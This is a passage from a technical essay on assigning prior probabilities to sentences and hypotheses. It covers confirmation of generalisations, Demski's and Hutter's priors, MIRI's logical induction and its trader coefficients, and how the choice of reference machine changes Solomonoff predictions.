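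The rival implies φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and every later instance, but also that φ fails for some object without a name. It is consistent, so the random theory may begin with it, which gives it positive probability. No instance can count against it, so the probability of the generalisation can't rise above a/(a + b), where a is its prior probability and b is the rival's. Both claims imply φ(n+1), and its probability given all earlier instances still goes to 1.

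Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, worked out exactly what a prior needs in order to confirm generalisations. They build on Gaifman's work, in particular Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, and extend it to higher-order logic. Two conditions matter:

- The Gaifman condition requires the probability of "φ holds of everything" to equal the limit of the probabilities that φ holds of the first n named objects.
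- The Cournot condition requires positive probability for every sentence that has a separating model.

A model of a sentence is a possible world in which the sentence is true. A model is separating if any two definable functions that differ in it differ for some object that has a name. The rival above has no separating model. If we treat φ as a function with the values true and false, then in any world where the rival is true, φ differs from the function "always true", but only for objects without names.

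Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior can confirm every generalisation that has a separating model if and only if it meets both conditions. The main step is short. A generalisation implies its instances, so

P(generalisation given n instances) = P(generalisation) / P(n instances).

This ratio goes to 1 exactly when its denominator falls to P(generalisation) and P(generalisation) is positive. The Gaifman condition ensures that the denominator falls to this value, and the Cournot condition ensures that the value is positive.

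The Gaifman condition gives probability zero to sentences without separating models, even consistent ones, so it conflicts with giving every consistent sentence positive probability. We have to choose between ruling out no consistent sentence, as Demski does, and becoming certain of generalisations in the limit, as Hutter and colleagues do. The choice also depends on the language. Hutter and colleagues warn that adding an operator for "the object such that …" would give names to the unnamed objects. We could then no longer confirm a generalisation by observing only the ordinary numbers.

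The proof that such priors exist gives a way to choose weights. We list all the sentences that have a separating model, pick one such model for each, and give the model of the i-th sentence a mass of 1/(i(i+1)). If we pick the same model more than once, its masses add up. The probability of a sentence is the total mass of the models in which it is true. Hutter and colleagues show that a prior meets the Cournot condition exactly when we can write it as a mixture with positive weights that sum to 1, in which the i-th component gives the i-th sentence probability 1. If the components also meet the Gaifman condition, the mixture does too, and any positive weights that sum to 1 are then enough for confirmation in the limit.

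They matter much more in the short term. Suppose "all ravens are black" has prior probability p, and the only alternative is that a fair coin decides the colour of each raven. After n black ravens, the probability that all are black is

p / (p + (1 − p) × 2^-n).

If the generalisation takes 100 bits to write and has a weight of 2^-100, its probability reaches 0.999 after 110 ravens. In a list ordered by length, a 100-bit sentence may come at around position i = 2^100, where the mass 1/(i(i+1)) is about 2^-200. It then needs 210 ravens to reach the same probability.

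Equal weights can prevent learning here, as they did for bit sequences. Hutter and colleagues describe a prior that covers only the sentences "raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on, and makes all combinations of truth values equally probable. Under this prior, we remain certain that a raven of another colour exists, however many black ravens we see. They conclude that a prior has to take general statements into account from the start, even if we will only ask about individual ravens.

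### When 90 per cent of the instances are true

In December 2013 a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to find the best prior for a mathematician who can keep only a finite stock of sentences in mind. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, lists four properties that the participants wanted besides logical coherence:

1. A program should be able to compute the prior, and to approximate quickly the effect of accepting a new axiom.
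2. As the stock grows to include the whole language, the probabilities should approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which sentences join.
3. A sentence of length l should have a probability of at least 2^-l, unless coherence forces it to zero.
4. If we learn that 90 per cent of a long list of statements are true, each particular one should have a probability of about 0.9, unless logic dictates otherwise.

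The third property has a drawback, which follows from the work of Hutter and colleagues. A prior with this property keeps the probability of the unnamed-object rival above a fixed positive number however large the stock becomes, so it can't become certain of the corresponding generalisation.

Hahn reports that Demski's prior has the second and third properties but seems to fail the fourth, a failure Paul Christiano was the first to notice. Let φ(1), φ(2), … up to φ(10^100) be logically unrelated statements, and suppose we learn that exactly 90 per cent of them are true. As the random theory is built, a fair coin decides each statement that comes up. After about 2 × 10^99 statements, no more can be false, so the remaining 8 × 10^99 must be true. If the statements came up in a random order, each would have a probability of 0.9. But those with short names tend to come up first, so φ(1) gets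 a probability of about 0.5, as does φ(c) for an enormous number c with a short formula.

For example, we might know that exactly one of three statements a, b and c is true. If the process always considers a first and then b, it assigns probability 1/2 to a and 1/4 each to b and c. Nothing we know distinguishes the three, so each should get 1/3.

In an online discussion of the result, one objection was that Bayes' rule would remove the effect. If fair coins settle all the statements, all combinations with 90 per cent true are equally probable, so each statement gets 0.9. But this assumes that the 90 per cent came about by luck, which has a probability of about 2^-(5 × 10^99). A random theory is vastly more likely to contain the 90 per cent because it drew that sentence, or one that implies it, early on, and the rest then goes much as Hahn describes. Another reply is stronger. Some orderly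 theories, such as "φ(i) is true unless i is divisible by 10", also imply the 90 per cent, and they become more probable as well. The probability of φ(c) is therefore an average over such theories and those in which coins settle the remaining statements. It needn't be very close to 0.5, but there is no reason for it to be 0.9.

Hahn describes three unfinished ideas for a repair. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent prior that maximises a quantity resembling entropy, in which short sentences count for more. Hahn considers a second idea most promising, which is to condition instead on the statement that a randomly drawn φ(i) is true with probability 90 per cent, where short ones are more likely to be drawn. The language would then need a way to refer to the weights. The third idea is to replace the φ(i) with a shorter set of sentences that determines them all.

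### Short sentences and restatements

Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether a prior over sentences should favour short ones. One saw nothing intrinsically good in the bias and regarded it as a trick to keep an infinite sum finite. If there were only finitely many sentences, this participant argued, we could draw them uniformly and treat simplicity as something to learn about the world. Another replied that such a prior wouldn't prefer simpler theories, so it couldn't serve as a general theory of induction.

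Both sides overlook how much of the bias towards short sentences remains when sentences are drawn uniformly. Suppose the stock contains every sentence of up to L bits, and let A be a sentence of 20 bits. The chance of drawing A first is only about 2^-L. But A also follows from every sentence of the form "A and B". If the number of sentences doubles with each extra bit, about one sentence in 2^(20+c) has this form, where c is the number of bits needed to write "and". Drawing any of these first would put A into the theory, unless B contradicts A. A therefore gets a probability of around 2^-(20+c) or more, however large L is. The grammar thus favours short sentences, as random bits favour short programs. Whether a uniform prior has this effect depends on what it is uniform over. The uniform prior over ravens does not, because its stock contains no general statements.

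Restatements raise a similar problem. "A" and "A and A" are equivalent, and a language may have many more ways to express one claim than another. The number of restatements can affect a claim's probability even if equivalent sentences must have equal probabilities. Suppose the only sentences that can be drawn are A and its negation, and each is equally likely to be drawn first. A then has a probability of 1/2. If we add one equally likely restatement of A, two of the three possible first draws make A true, so A and its restatement each have a probability of 2/3.

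In the construction of Hutter and colleagues, restatements also raise a claim's probability, because each has its own place in the list and adds its mass to some model in which the claim is true. We could list only one sentence from each group of equivalents, but no program can always tell whether two sentences are equivalent. Weights placed directly on combinations of truth values don't depend on wording, but if they are uniform, observed cases don't change the probabilities of unobserved ones.

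The effect is usually modest when measured in bits. A thousand restatements, each as probable as the original, make a difference of about 10 bits. The order of the axioms has a comparable effect in Demski's process. The first five draws can produce the same five axioms in 120 orders, which makes a difference of about 7 bits.

Dai's sum also counts every definition of an object. For programs, the codeword construction limits how much any single string gains from counting all its programs instead of only the shortest. The same construction for definitions would need a formula, in the same language as the definitions, that defines the total weight of an object's definitions. Tarski's theorem rules out the obvious way of writing that formula, so we have no guarantee that the total stays within a constant factor of the weight of the shortest definition.

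### How the errors depend on the weights

None of the proposals above has a bound on prediction errors, but we can derive one for a mixture of definable hypotheses. Call a measure μ arithmetically definable if some formula of first-order arithmetic states, for every string x and fraction q, whether μ(x) is greater than q. There are only countably many formulas, so we can give every such measure a positive weight. The proof that the cumulative error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the true measure's weight, uses dominance and doesn't require the forecasts to be computable, so it still holds. If the true measure has a definition of 40 symbols from an alphabet of 32, and we weight definitions by length, the bound is 200 × ln 2, or about 139.

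We lose the mixture's ability to correct its own weights. For lower semicomputable semimeasures, the mixture ξ* with universal weights is itself one of the hypotheses, so even badly chosen weights add at most a fixed number of bits to the loss, the same for every hypothesis. A mixture ξ of all the arithmetically definable measures can't be one of its own hypotheses, whatever positive weights we use. This follows from Putnam's argument against computable predictors, which a commenter on Dai's post extends to every predictor we can formalise.

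ξ is not arithmetically definable. If it were, Putnam's sequence against it would be definable too, and the hypothesis that predicts this sequence with certainty would be on the list. Dominance would then keep ξ's probability for the sequence above a fixed positive number, which contradicts the fact that this probability at least halves with every symbol. The same argument shows that no arithmetically definable measure dominates all the others.

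The universal mixture escapes because no program can compute its forecasts, and Putnam's sequence against it is not among its own hypotheses.

A partial correction is still possible. We can rank formulas by the number of times they switch between "for all" and "there exists". For each number k, arithmetic can define truth for sentences with at most k switches, and so it can also define a well-weighted mixture ξₖ of all measures whose definitions have at most k switches. This ξₖ is on the full list at some position jₖ. If h is one of the measures it covers, any positive weights w give h a cost of at most

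(the cost of h in ξₖ) + log2(1/w(jₖ)) bits.

The second term is the same for every hypothesis up to level k, but it grows without limit as k increases. A mixture ξₖ can't dominate hypotheses at much higher levels, so infinitely many of these mixtures are different, and their weights must approach zero. If ξ₁, ξ₂ and ξ₃ are at positions 10, 20 and 30, for example, the weights 2^-i give corrections of 10, 20 and 30 bits, while the weights 2^-(2^i) give corrections of 1,024, about a million and about a billion bits.

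For some positive weights w, no single constant is enough, even if we can use other entries on the list. To construct such weights, let v be the weights we wanted to use. For each m, we mix only the first m measures on the list, with fractions as weights. This finite mixture is definable, and so is the sequence sₘ that always continues with the symbol less likely under the mixture. We then choose w so that, for every m, all entries after the m-th have a total weight of at most 2^-m × v(sₘ). The first m entries give long beginnings of sₘ almost no probability, and the later ones can't contribute more than their total weight. In the limit, the log loss of the w-mixture on sₘ is therefore at least m bits more than the bound for v. Since m can be as large as we like, the extra loss is unbounded.

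In the example of the aliens' truth device, a mixture of arithmetically definable hypotheses can give positive weight, for every k, to "the device is right about every sentence of arithmetic with at most k switches", but none to "the device is right about every sentence of arithmetic". However well the device has done on sentences with at most k switches, predicting its answers to sentences with more switches relies on hypotheses whose prior weights may be far smaller.

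## Weights over trading strategies in logical induction

No program can compute a mixture of all the definable hypotheses. Logical induction, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2016, is a computable method for assigning probabilities to sentences. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a short account of it. The method assigns weights to trading strategies instead of hypotheses. A strategy doesn't have to predict everything, and may only detect that two prices are inconsistent.

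### Prices that no trader can exploit

Logical induction treats each sentence as a stock worth $1 a share if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the predictor sets a price for every sentence and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 50 cents means the predictor assigns the sentence a probability of 1/2. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds sentences to a list of proved ones. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

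A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy on each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, based on all prices up to and including that day's. These amounts must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change can't make the trade jump. Without this rule, a trader could buy the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, profiting at every possible price. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between.

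We also need to value a trader's shares while most sentences are still unproved, so we value them in each plausible world. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the prover's list true. A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices. A predictor that meets it is called a logical inductor.

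For example, suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and the sentence is proved on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day never risks more than $50, and after the proof it gains 50 cents a day forever. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody proves. If the prover's list contains "A or B" while A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

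### The coefficients

The algorithm that proves logical inductors exist simulates a market in which every polynomial-time trader takes part.

1. List all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. Trader k is the program in the k-th pair, stopped at its limit. It doesn't trade before day k, or on days when it fails to produce a valid strategy in time.
2. Run each trader under every budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars. The budgeted version scales its trades down so that it can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. It stops for good once the original trader's losses would have reached b dollars.
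3. Multiply the trades of trader k with budget b by 2^(-k-b), and add up the results for all k and b.
4. Search for prices at which this combined trade gains at most 2^-n dollars on day n in any world.

Suitable prices exist by Brouwer's fixed point theorem. Suppose a rule raises the price of whatever the combined trade buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trade buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm tries lists of fractions as prices until one comes close enough.

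The coefficient 2^(-k-b) is the weight of trader k with a budget of b dollars. It scales the trader's possible losses along with its trades, so this budget puts b × 2^(-k-b) dollars at risk.

| Trader | Coefficient, $1 budget | Coefficient, $2 budget | Coefficient, $3 budget | Money at risk, all budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 50 cents |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 25 cents |
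| 20 | 2^-21 | 2^-22 | 2^-23 | about 0.0002 cents |

The last column adds up to $2 over all traders. The combined trade gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1 over all time. Even if all the other versions lose everything they have at risk, one version can therefore contribute less than $3 to the total. Dividing by its coefficient gives

net gain of trader k with budget b < 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars

on every day and in every plausible world. A trader that exploited the prices would have a budget large enough never to restrict it, and that version's gains would eventually break this bound.

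Other coefficients work too, as long as the total money at risk is finite, which is a stronger condition than requiring the coefficients to have a finite sum. For example, if 2^-k/(b(b+1)) replaces 2^(-k-b), the coefficients add up to 1, but the money at risk is infinite and the proof fails.

### Guarantees that hold for any coefficients

Many properties follow from the criterion alone, so they hold for every choice of coefficients that passes this test. The price of each sentence converges, since otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy it at a low price and sell it at a high one. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1. Demski's approximation also converges to coherent probabilities, but logical inductors can recognise patterns among theorems before the prover reaches them, which Garrabrant and colleagues call outpacing the deductive process.

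Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each input n, we can run the program to prove that the output is one of these numbers, but this may take an enormous amount of time. The sentence stating this for input n is still easy to write down. A logical inductor's price for that sentence on day n goes to $1 as n grows. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again.

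When no efficient method can find a pattern in which statements of a sequence are true, their prices settle on the frequency of true statements. For example, if late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the n-th digit of π is a 7" is near 10 cents on day n for large n.

None of this guarantees good prices on any particular day. We could change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to zero, and it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit the altered prices only if some trader can exploit the original ones. Like the convergence theorem for Bayesian mixtures, the logical induction criterion allows prices to be useless for longer than a human lifetime.

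### How long bad prices can last

The coefficients do limit some early errors. Suppose a program writes out one theorem a day, the prover confirms it the next day, and the market sometimes prices a new theorem at 90 cents or less. A trader that buys one share each time gains at least 10 cents per error. If that trader is number 20 on the list, the bound for a $1 budget limits its gain to about $6.3 million, so the market can make at most about 63 million of these errors.

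A trader that reinvests its gains gives a much tighter bound. It starts with 50 cents and each time buys as many shares as it could afford at 90 cents. Its purchases taper off just above that price to keep the strategy continuous. Its money grows by at least a ninth with each error, so the bound is 155 errors if this trader is number 20 and 286 if it is number 40. The bound now grows with the logarithm of the reciprocal of the coefficient, as the log-loss bound does for Bayesian mixtures.

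A trader's position on the list still matters a great deal. If we list programs in order of length, a 30-bit program may be around position one billion. With the factor 2^-k, that trader must double its money about a billion times before the bound has any effect, compared with about 60 times with 1/(k(k+1)). With either factor, step 1 keeps the trader out of the market until day one billion.

When proofs are slow, a bound on the number of errors gives little information about when they occur. Suppose a theorem written out on day n is proved on day 2^n. A trader that puts all its money into the theorem of day 20 gets it back around day one million. If it then puts everything into that day's theorem, it must wait until about day 2^1,000,000. It could spread its money over many theorems, but each purchase would then be smaller and do less to correct the prices.

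No computable rate of convergence holds for all sentences. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every ε, a day after which the sentence's price stays above 1 − ε if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do in general. We would search for a proof while also searching, across all ε, for a price of at most 1 − ε after the day computed for that ε. One of the searches would succeed, since the price of an unprovable sentence converges to a limit below 1.

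The original paper on logical induction gave no convergence rates and left open how computing time trades off against speed of convergence. No general rate seems to have appeared since, though rates may exist for special cases, such as theorems with prompt proofs.

### Limiting prices of undecidable sentences

The coefficients can affect the limiting price of an undecidable sentence, which the axioms neither prove nor disprove. If a sentence is provable or disprovable, they affect only how its price approaches 1 or 0.

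Let B be a sentence symbol that the axioms don't mention, and take a logical inductor whose price for B converges to 0.7. Its mirror image gives each sentence the price the original gives that sentence with B replaced by "not B". If a trader could exploit the mirror image, another could exploit the original by making the corresponding trades. The mirror image is therefore also a logical inductor, but its price for B converges to 0.3, so we can't choose between the two using the logical induction criterion alone.

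As a simplified example of how coefficients affect such a limit, suppose only two traders deal in B. At a price of p, one holds 0.8 − p shares and the other 0.2 − p, where a negative number means shares sold. If their coefficients are 1/4 and 1/8, their weighted positions cancel at a price of 0.6. If we swap the coefficients, the positions cancel at 0.4. No proof will ever settle B, so the price can stay at either value forever.

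The logical induction criterion keeps the prices of undecidable sentences away from 0 and 1. A trader could start with $1 and spend 50 cents on a share of such a sentence when its price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect more and more shares for less than $1 in total. Since the sentence remains true in some plausible world, the trader's possible gains would have no limit, which the criterion forbids.

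The Occam bounds say how far from 0 and 1 the limits must stay. Let κ(φ) be the length of the shortest input that makes a universal machine output the sentence φ, a close relative of the description length K. For some constant C > 0 that doesn't depend on φ,

limiting price of φ ≥ C × 2^-κ(φ) if φ is not disprovable,

limiting price of φ ≤ 1 − C × 2^-κ(φ) if φ is not provable.

There is a similar result for predicting sequences. Let the symbols B₁, B₂, … stand for the bits of a sequence about which the axioms say nothing, and let P(x) be the limiting price of the sentence "the sequence begins with x". Then P dominates the universal predictor M:

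P(x) ≥ C × M(x) for every string x,

where C is again a positive constant.

The preference for simple sentences and strings comes from traders, not from a rule in the algorithm. These traders calculate increasing lower bounds on M(x) and buy any string whose price is much too low by comparison. Suppose trader k does this and tries to turn each dollar it spends into R dollars, where R is more than 12 × 2^k. The bound on its gains means it can't succeed, and the proof of dominance then gives a C of about 1/(8R). If k is 1,000 and R is 2^1004, the guaranteed C is about 2^-1007. This is tiny, but it adds at most about 1,007 bits of log loss on any sequence. The trader corrects badly chosen weights, as the universal mixture does when it is on its own list of hypotheses.

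M doesn't dominate P in return. Consider the sequences whose i-th bit matches the output of the i-th program whenever that program halts with output 0 or 1, and is arbitrary otherwise. No program can compute any of these sequences, but a program can list the requirements that define them, and P gives positive probability to any consistent list of this kind. M gives these sequences a total probability of zero. If the total were positive, then after some finite beginning, most of M's probability would be on sequences that meet the requirements, and a program could compute such a sequence by taking a majority vote at each bit.

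A program can compute the prices for any given day, but not P, so Garrabrant and colleagues claim that logical inductors perform universal empirical induction only "given enough time to think".

### Even and odd bits

*Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, by the pseudonymous cousin_it (2018), proposed applying the universal mixture to mathematics without any traders. It returned to an idea Demski had rejected, which was to treat numbered sentences as bits for the mixture to predict. We would search for proofs and condition the mixture on each bit as we found it, in whatever order the proofs came. The mixture was supposed to learn any computable regularity, such as "if A and 'A implies B' are provable, so is B", and then predict bits before the search reached them.

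Vanessa Kosoy asked cousin_it for a proof of this claim. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff's predictor learns deterministic rules that cover only some of the bits. Kosoy knew of no proof for general relationships between bits. If a rule makes two future bits equal, for instance, nobody had shown that the mixture gives them equal probabilities before either appears.

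cousin_it retracted the claim and supplied a small mixture that fails to learn. One hypothesis says that even-numbered bits are 0 and odd-numbered bits are random, and the other says the reverse. Each has weight 1/2, and the actual sequence is all zeros. The weight of the first hypothesis then alternates between 1/2 and 1/3 for ever, although its claim about the even bits is always right. The mixture never gives the next 0 a probability above 3/4.

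Wei Dai raised a different problem. A short program could search all proofs of up to 10^100 characters, print the bits they settle and toss a coin for the rest. Its output would agree with every proof we could ever find, so programs like it would soon have almost all the weight. But they would be useless for judging a conjecture before we have time to prove it. cousin_it suggested trying a speed prior next. Charlie Steiner warned that judging programs by speed alone would favour a table of stored answers, and the two agreed that some combination of length and running time made more sense.

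Garrabrant's objection in the same discussion concerns Bayesian mixtures more generally. Suppose that every even bit is 1, the odd bits are uncomputable, and the mixture includes an uncomputable hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly. This hypothesis can gain weight on the odd bits, worsen the mixture's forecast for an even bit by predicting it badly, and regain the lost weight on later odd bits.

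For example, let *Plain* be the hypothesis that even bits are 1 and odd bits are fair coin tosses. Let *Expert* predict every bit correctly with certainty, except that at every fourth even bit it gives the wrong symbol, 0, a probability of 90 per cent. Over eight bits, *Expert* gains a factor of 2^4 = 16 on *Plain* from the odd bits and loses a factor of 10 on the bad forecast. Its weight relative to *Plain* therefore grows by a factor of 1.6 every eight bits, without limit, and a mixture of the two will go on giving about 90 per cent to the wrong symbol at every fourth even bit. The mixture's total log loss is still lower than *Plain*'s, so this doesn't violate any of the bounds on total loss.

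The failure disappears if we also include *Corrected*, which copies *Expert* on the odd bits and always predicts 1 on the even ones. Even if *Corrected* starts with only 2^-20 of *Expert*'s weight, it overtakes *Expert* after seven bad forecasts. The computable hypotheses are closed under such corrections, because a program can take any computable hypothesis and replace its forecasts for the even bits. Garrabrant argued that if Solomonoff's predictor gets such patterns right, this is because its hypothesis class is closed in this way, not because of how it combines the hypotheses. The weights affect how long the correction takes, but they can't fix the failure if the corrected hypothesis is missing.

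cousin_it replied that this was a complaint against Bayesian reasoning in general. Take any prior, and choose a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are always the ones the prior considers less likely. Then mix the prior equally with a hypothesis that knows the odd bits but treats the even bits as random. The mixture never gives an even bit more than a probability of 2/3 of being 1. Garrabrant agreed, with the qualification that the complaint applies only when the prior gives the real world zero probability. He thinks mathematics puts us in exactly this position, because no hypothesis available to the algorithm can predict all of it.

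Traders avoid the problem because they don't have to bet on questions they know nothing about. *Plain* has to forecast the odd bits too, and it loses weight to *Expert* on each of them. A trader can deal only in sentences of the form "this even bit is 1" and keep its money when an odd bit comes up. Suppose this trader is number 20, reinvests its gains and learns each bit a day after buying. Whenever the true sentence costs 10 cents or less, the trader can multiply its money by at least ten. The bound on its gains limits this to seven times, however much *Expert* earns on the odd bits. Adding *Expert* to the market with an extra dollar changes the 3 in the bound to a 4, but the limit is still seven times.

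A trader's coefficient is not the probability that the trader has the right theory of the world. Kosoy describes a logical inductor as depending on a collection of traders and a "prior" over them. Kosoy puts the word in quotation marks because it may take several traders to understand one environment. The prices also depend on how the algorithm chooses among acceptable sets of prices.

### Every logical inductor as a market

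John Wentworth showed that any logical inductor, not only the one built by the algorithm above, has the same prices as some market in which all polynomial-time traders take part. The proof adds a trader that always takes the opposite side of the others' combined trade, so that the market clears at the given prices. No trader can exploit these prices, so each one's gains are bounded. The extra trader's losses are therefore bounded too, and a large enough finite budget covers them.

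Each trader's gains are bounded, but with infinitely many traders the bounds may grow so fast down the list that their sum is infinite even after we multiply each one by 2^(-k-b). We can avoid this by giving smaller coefficients to the traders that could gain the most. So for each logical inductor, some choice of coefficients works, but this argument doesn't show that a single choice works for all of them. Even if we know the coefficients, we can't work out the prices without knowing what the extra trader does.

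The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor showed that no constant set of prices can be a logical inductor. For example, some trader could exploit a predictor that used a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day, even though those prices give every theorem a probability of 1 and every disprovable sentence a probability of 0.

For example, suppose the list on day n contains only theorems with proofs of at most n characters. That day, a trader buys n shares of a false sentence too long for the prover to have refuted yet, such as "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even" with 2n + 1 ones. The limiting price is zero, so the shares cost nothing. Until the prover refutes the sentence, they are worth n dollars in some plausible world. The trader's possible gains are therefore unbounded and it risks no money, even though every share it buys will turn out to be worthless.

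In an online discussion of Diffractor's result, one participant worried that the probabilities logical inductors approach fail the criterion. Another found this puzzling but not damaging, and described unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that constant prices can meet. As this participant remembered the theorem, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every possible theorem prover also meets the original criterion. Constant prices meet the weaker criterion only because they were fitted in advance to a particular theorem prover.

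## How much the choice of reference language changes predictions

Description length depends on the reference machine, so choosing the machine also determines the weights 2^-K. Defenders of these weights usually reply with the invariance theorem, which bounds the difference between a hypothesis's description lengths on any two universal machines by a constant. But that constant may be larger, in bits, than all the data we have.

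### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two reference machines. V is universal, so some codeword c makes it treat the rest of its input as U would. We can think of c as a translator, an interpreter for U's language written in V's. If we put c in front of U's shortest program for a hypothesis h, we get a program for h on V. Therefore

K_V(h) ≤ K_U(h) + length(c)

for every h. A translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, so the two description lengths never differ by more than the length of the longer translator. That length doesn't depend on h. For the program sums, dominance gives the matching result that M_V(x) is at least 2^-length(c) times M_U(x).

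Suppose both translators are 1,000 bits long, the size of only 125 characters of ordinary text. Changing the machine can then multiply or divide a hypothesis's weight by up to 2^1000, which can raise the bound on the cumulative error by up to 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. The higher bound allows about 34,700 more forecasts that miss the true probability by 0.1 or more.

In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) describe the choice of universal machine as "largely insignificant" in the practice of the field. They compare two machines with a fair coin and a very slightly biased one. On a long run of ones, the ratio of the coins' probabilities grows without limit, whereas the ratio for the machines never passes a fixed number. But if that number is 2^1000 and the biased coin gives 1 with probability 0.51, the coins' ratio reaches it only after about 35,000 ones. On shorter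 runs, the invariance theorem allows the machines to disagree by more than the coins do.

### Machines built to mislead

It is easy to build a machine on which a chosen hypothesis h has a one-bit description. The machine reads one bit. If the bit is 1, it generates output as h would, using the remaining bits as coin flips. If the bit is 0, it runs U on the remaining bits. This machine is universal, and its program sum is

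(1/2) h(x) + (1/2) M_U(x).

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove more generally that mixing a universal mixture with any lower semicomputable hypothesis gives another universal mixture, as long as the original keeps a positive weight.

Let h be "1,000 ones, then zeros", and suppose that M_U assigns a probability of 2^-10 to a run of 1,000 ones and almost the same to a run of 1,001. After 1,000 ones, the new machine assigns a probability of about 0.999 to a 0. If another 1 appears, it loses 10 bits on that symbol. Over the whole run it loses 11 bits, only one more than U, because it predicted the first 1,000 symbols better than U did.

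Other machines change which sequences are simple. Suppose a machine runs U but flips every output bit from the eleventh on. In an ordinary programming language, a two-line program can print ones forever, while printing ten ones and then zeros requires a counter. In the flipped language, the same two-line program prints ten ones and then zeros, and printing ones forever requires the counter. If U gives another 1 a probability of 0.99 after ten ones, the flipped machine gives it 0.01.

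Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls machines of this kind "gruesome", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is *grue* if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, but the next one is grue only if it is blue. Neth points out that whether green is simpler than grue depends on which operations are basic in the language. We also can't single out U as the original on mathematical grounds, since flipping the other machine's output gives U back.

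A long translator can leave predictions unchanged or change them greatly. One machine might ignore its first 1,000 bits and then run U. Every description becomes 1,000 bits longer, and Leike and Hutter note that when the shortest program is longer than m bits, the error bound no longer guarantees fewer than m errors. But the machine makes exactly the same predictions as U, because all the weights shrink by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. A second machine might read 1,000 bits and run U only if they are all 0, and otherwise copy the rest of its input to its output. It gives almost all its weight to a fair coin, like the bad mixture described earlier.

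| Machine | Length of the translator for U's programs | Extra log loss on an endless run of ones | Effect on the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores 1,000 bits, then runs U | 1,000 bits | none | none |
| Has a one-bit code for "1,000 ones, then zeros" | 1 bit | 1 bit | very wrong once, after 1,000 ones |
| Flips U's output from the eleventh symbol | length of the code that undoes the flip | at most the length of that code | wrong after ten ones, then recovers |
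| Copies its input unless the first 1,000 bits are all 0 | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | close to 1/2 for about 1,000 symbols |

The first and last machines need equally long translators, but the first is as good as U and the last is useless for a thousand symbols. Translator length only limits how much a change of machine can worsen predictions, and the change may not worsen them at all. Requiring a short definition wouldn't exclude the last machine, because its definition is short too.

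We can obtain almost any early forecasts we like. If we give nearly all the weight to a computable predictor that assigns positive probability to every string of n symbols, and the rest to M_U, we get a universal mixture whose first n forecasts are as close as we want to that predictor's. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) acknowledge this freedom in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, and it is one reason they don't try to defend simplicity in an absolute sense.

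### Neth's dilemma

There are two familiar objections to Solomonoff's predictor, and each has a familiar reply. Neth argues that nobody can use both replies.

One objection is that the predictor is subjective because nothing singles out a reference machine. Defenders reply that the choice stops mattering in the long run. Any two universal mixtures agree on which events have probability zero, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, the probabilities they assign to future events converge with probability 1. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they will be close after a small number of observations, such as ten emeralds, but Neth grants for the sake of argument that eventual agreement provides some kind of objectivity.

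The other objection is that the predictor is useless because no program can compute it. The reply is that we can approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for programs after a set time. The uncomputable predictor then serves as a standard for the methods we use in practice.

The merging theorem does not apply to every pair of approximations. A usable approximation must be computable. Neth also requires it to be a probability measure, because anyone whose probabilities don't add up properly will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Let p be such an approximation. By Putnam's argument, there is a computable sequence D to which p gives probability zero. A different approximation q may give D positive probability. In that case, p and q differ on which events have probability zero, so the theorem does not apply to them.

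For example, let q be an equal mixture of p and the hypothesis "the sequence is D", and suppose the data follow D. After ten symbols, q gives each further symbol of D a probability of at least 0.999, while p never gives one more than 1/2. The probability that the sequence will follow D forever approaches 1 under q and remains 0 under p.

Neth uses a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart to generalise this example. Whenever q gives positive probability to something that p excludes, q also gives positive probability to polarisation, where the same evidence moves p and q towards maximal disagreement. In the example, q gives polarisation a probability of at least 1/2.

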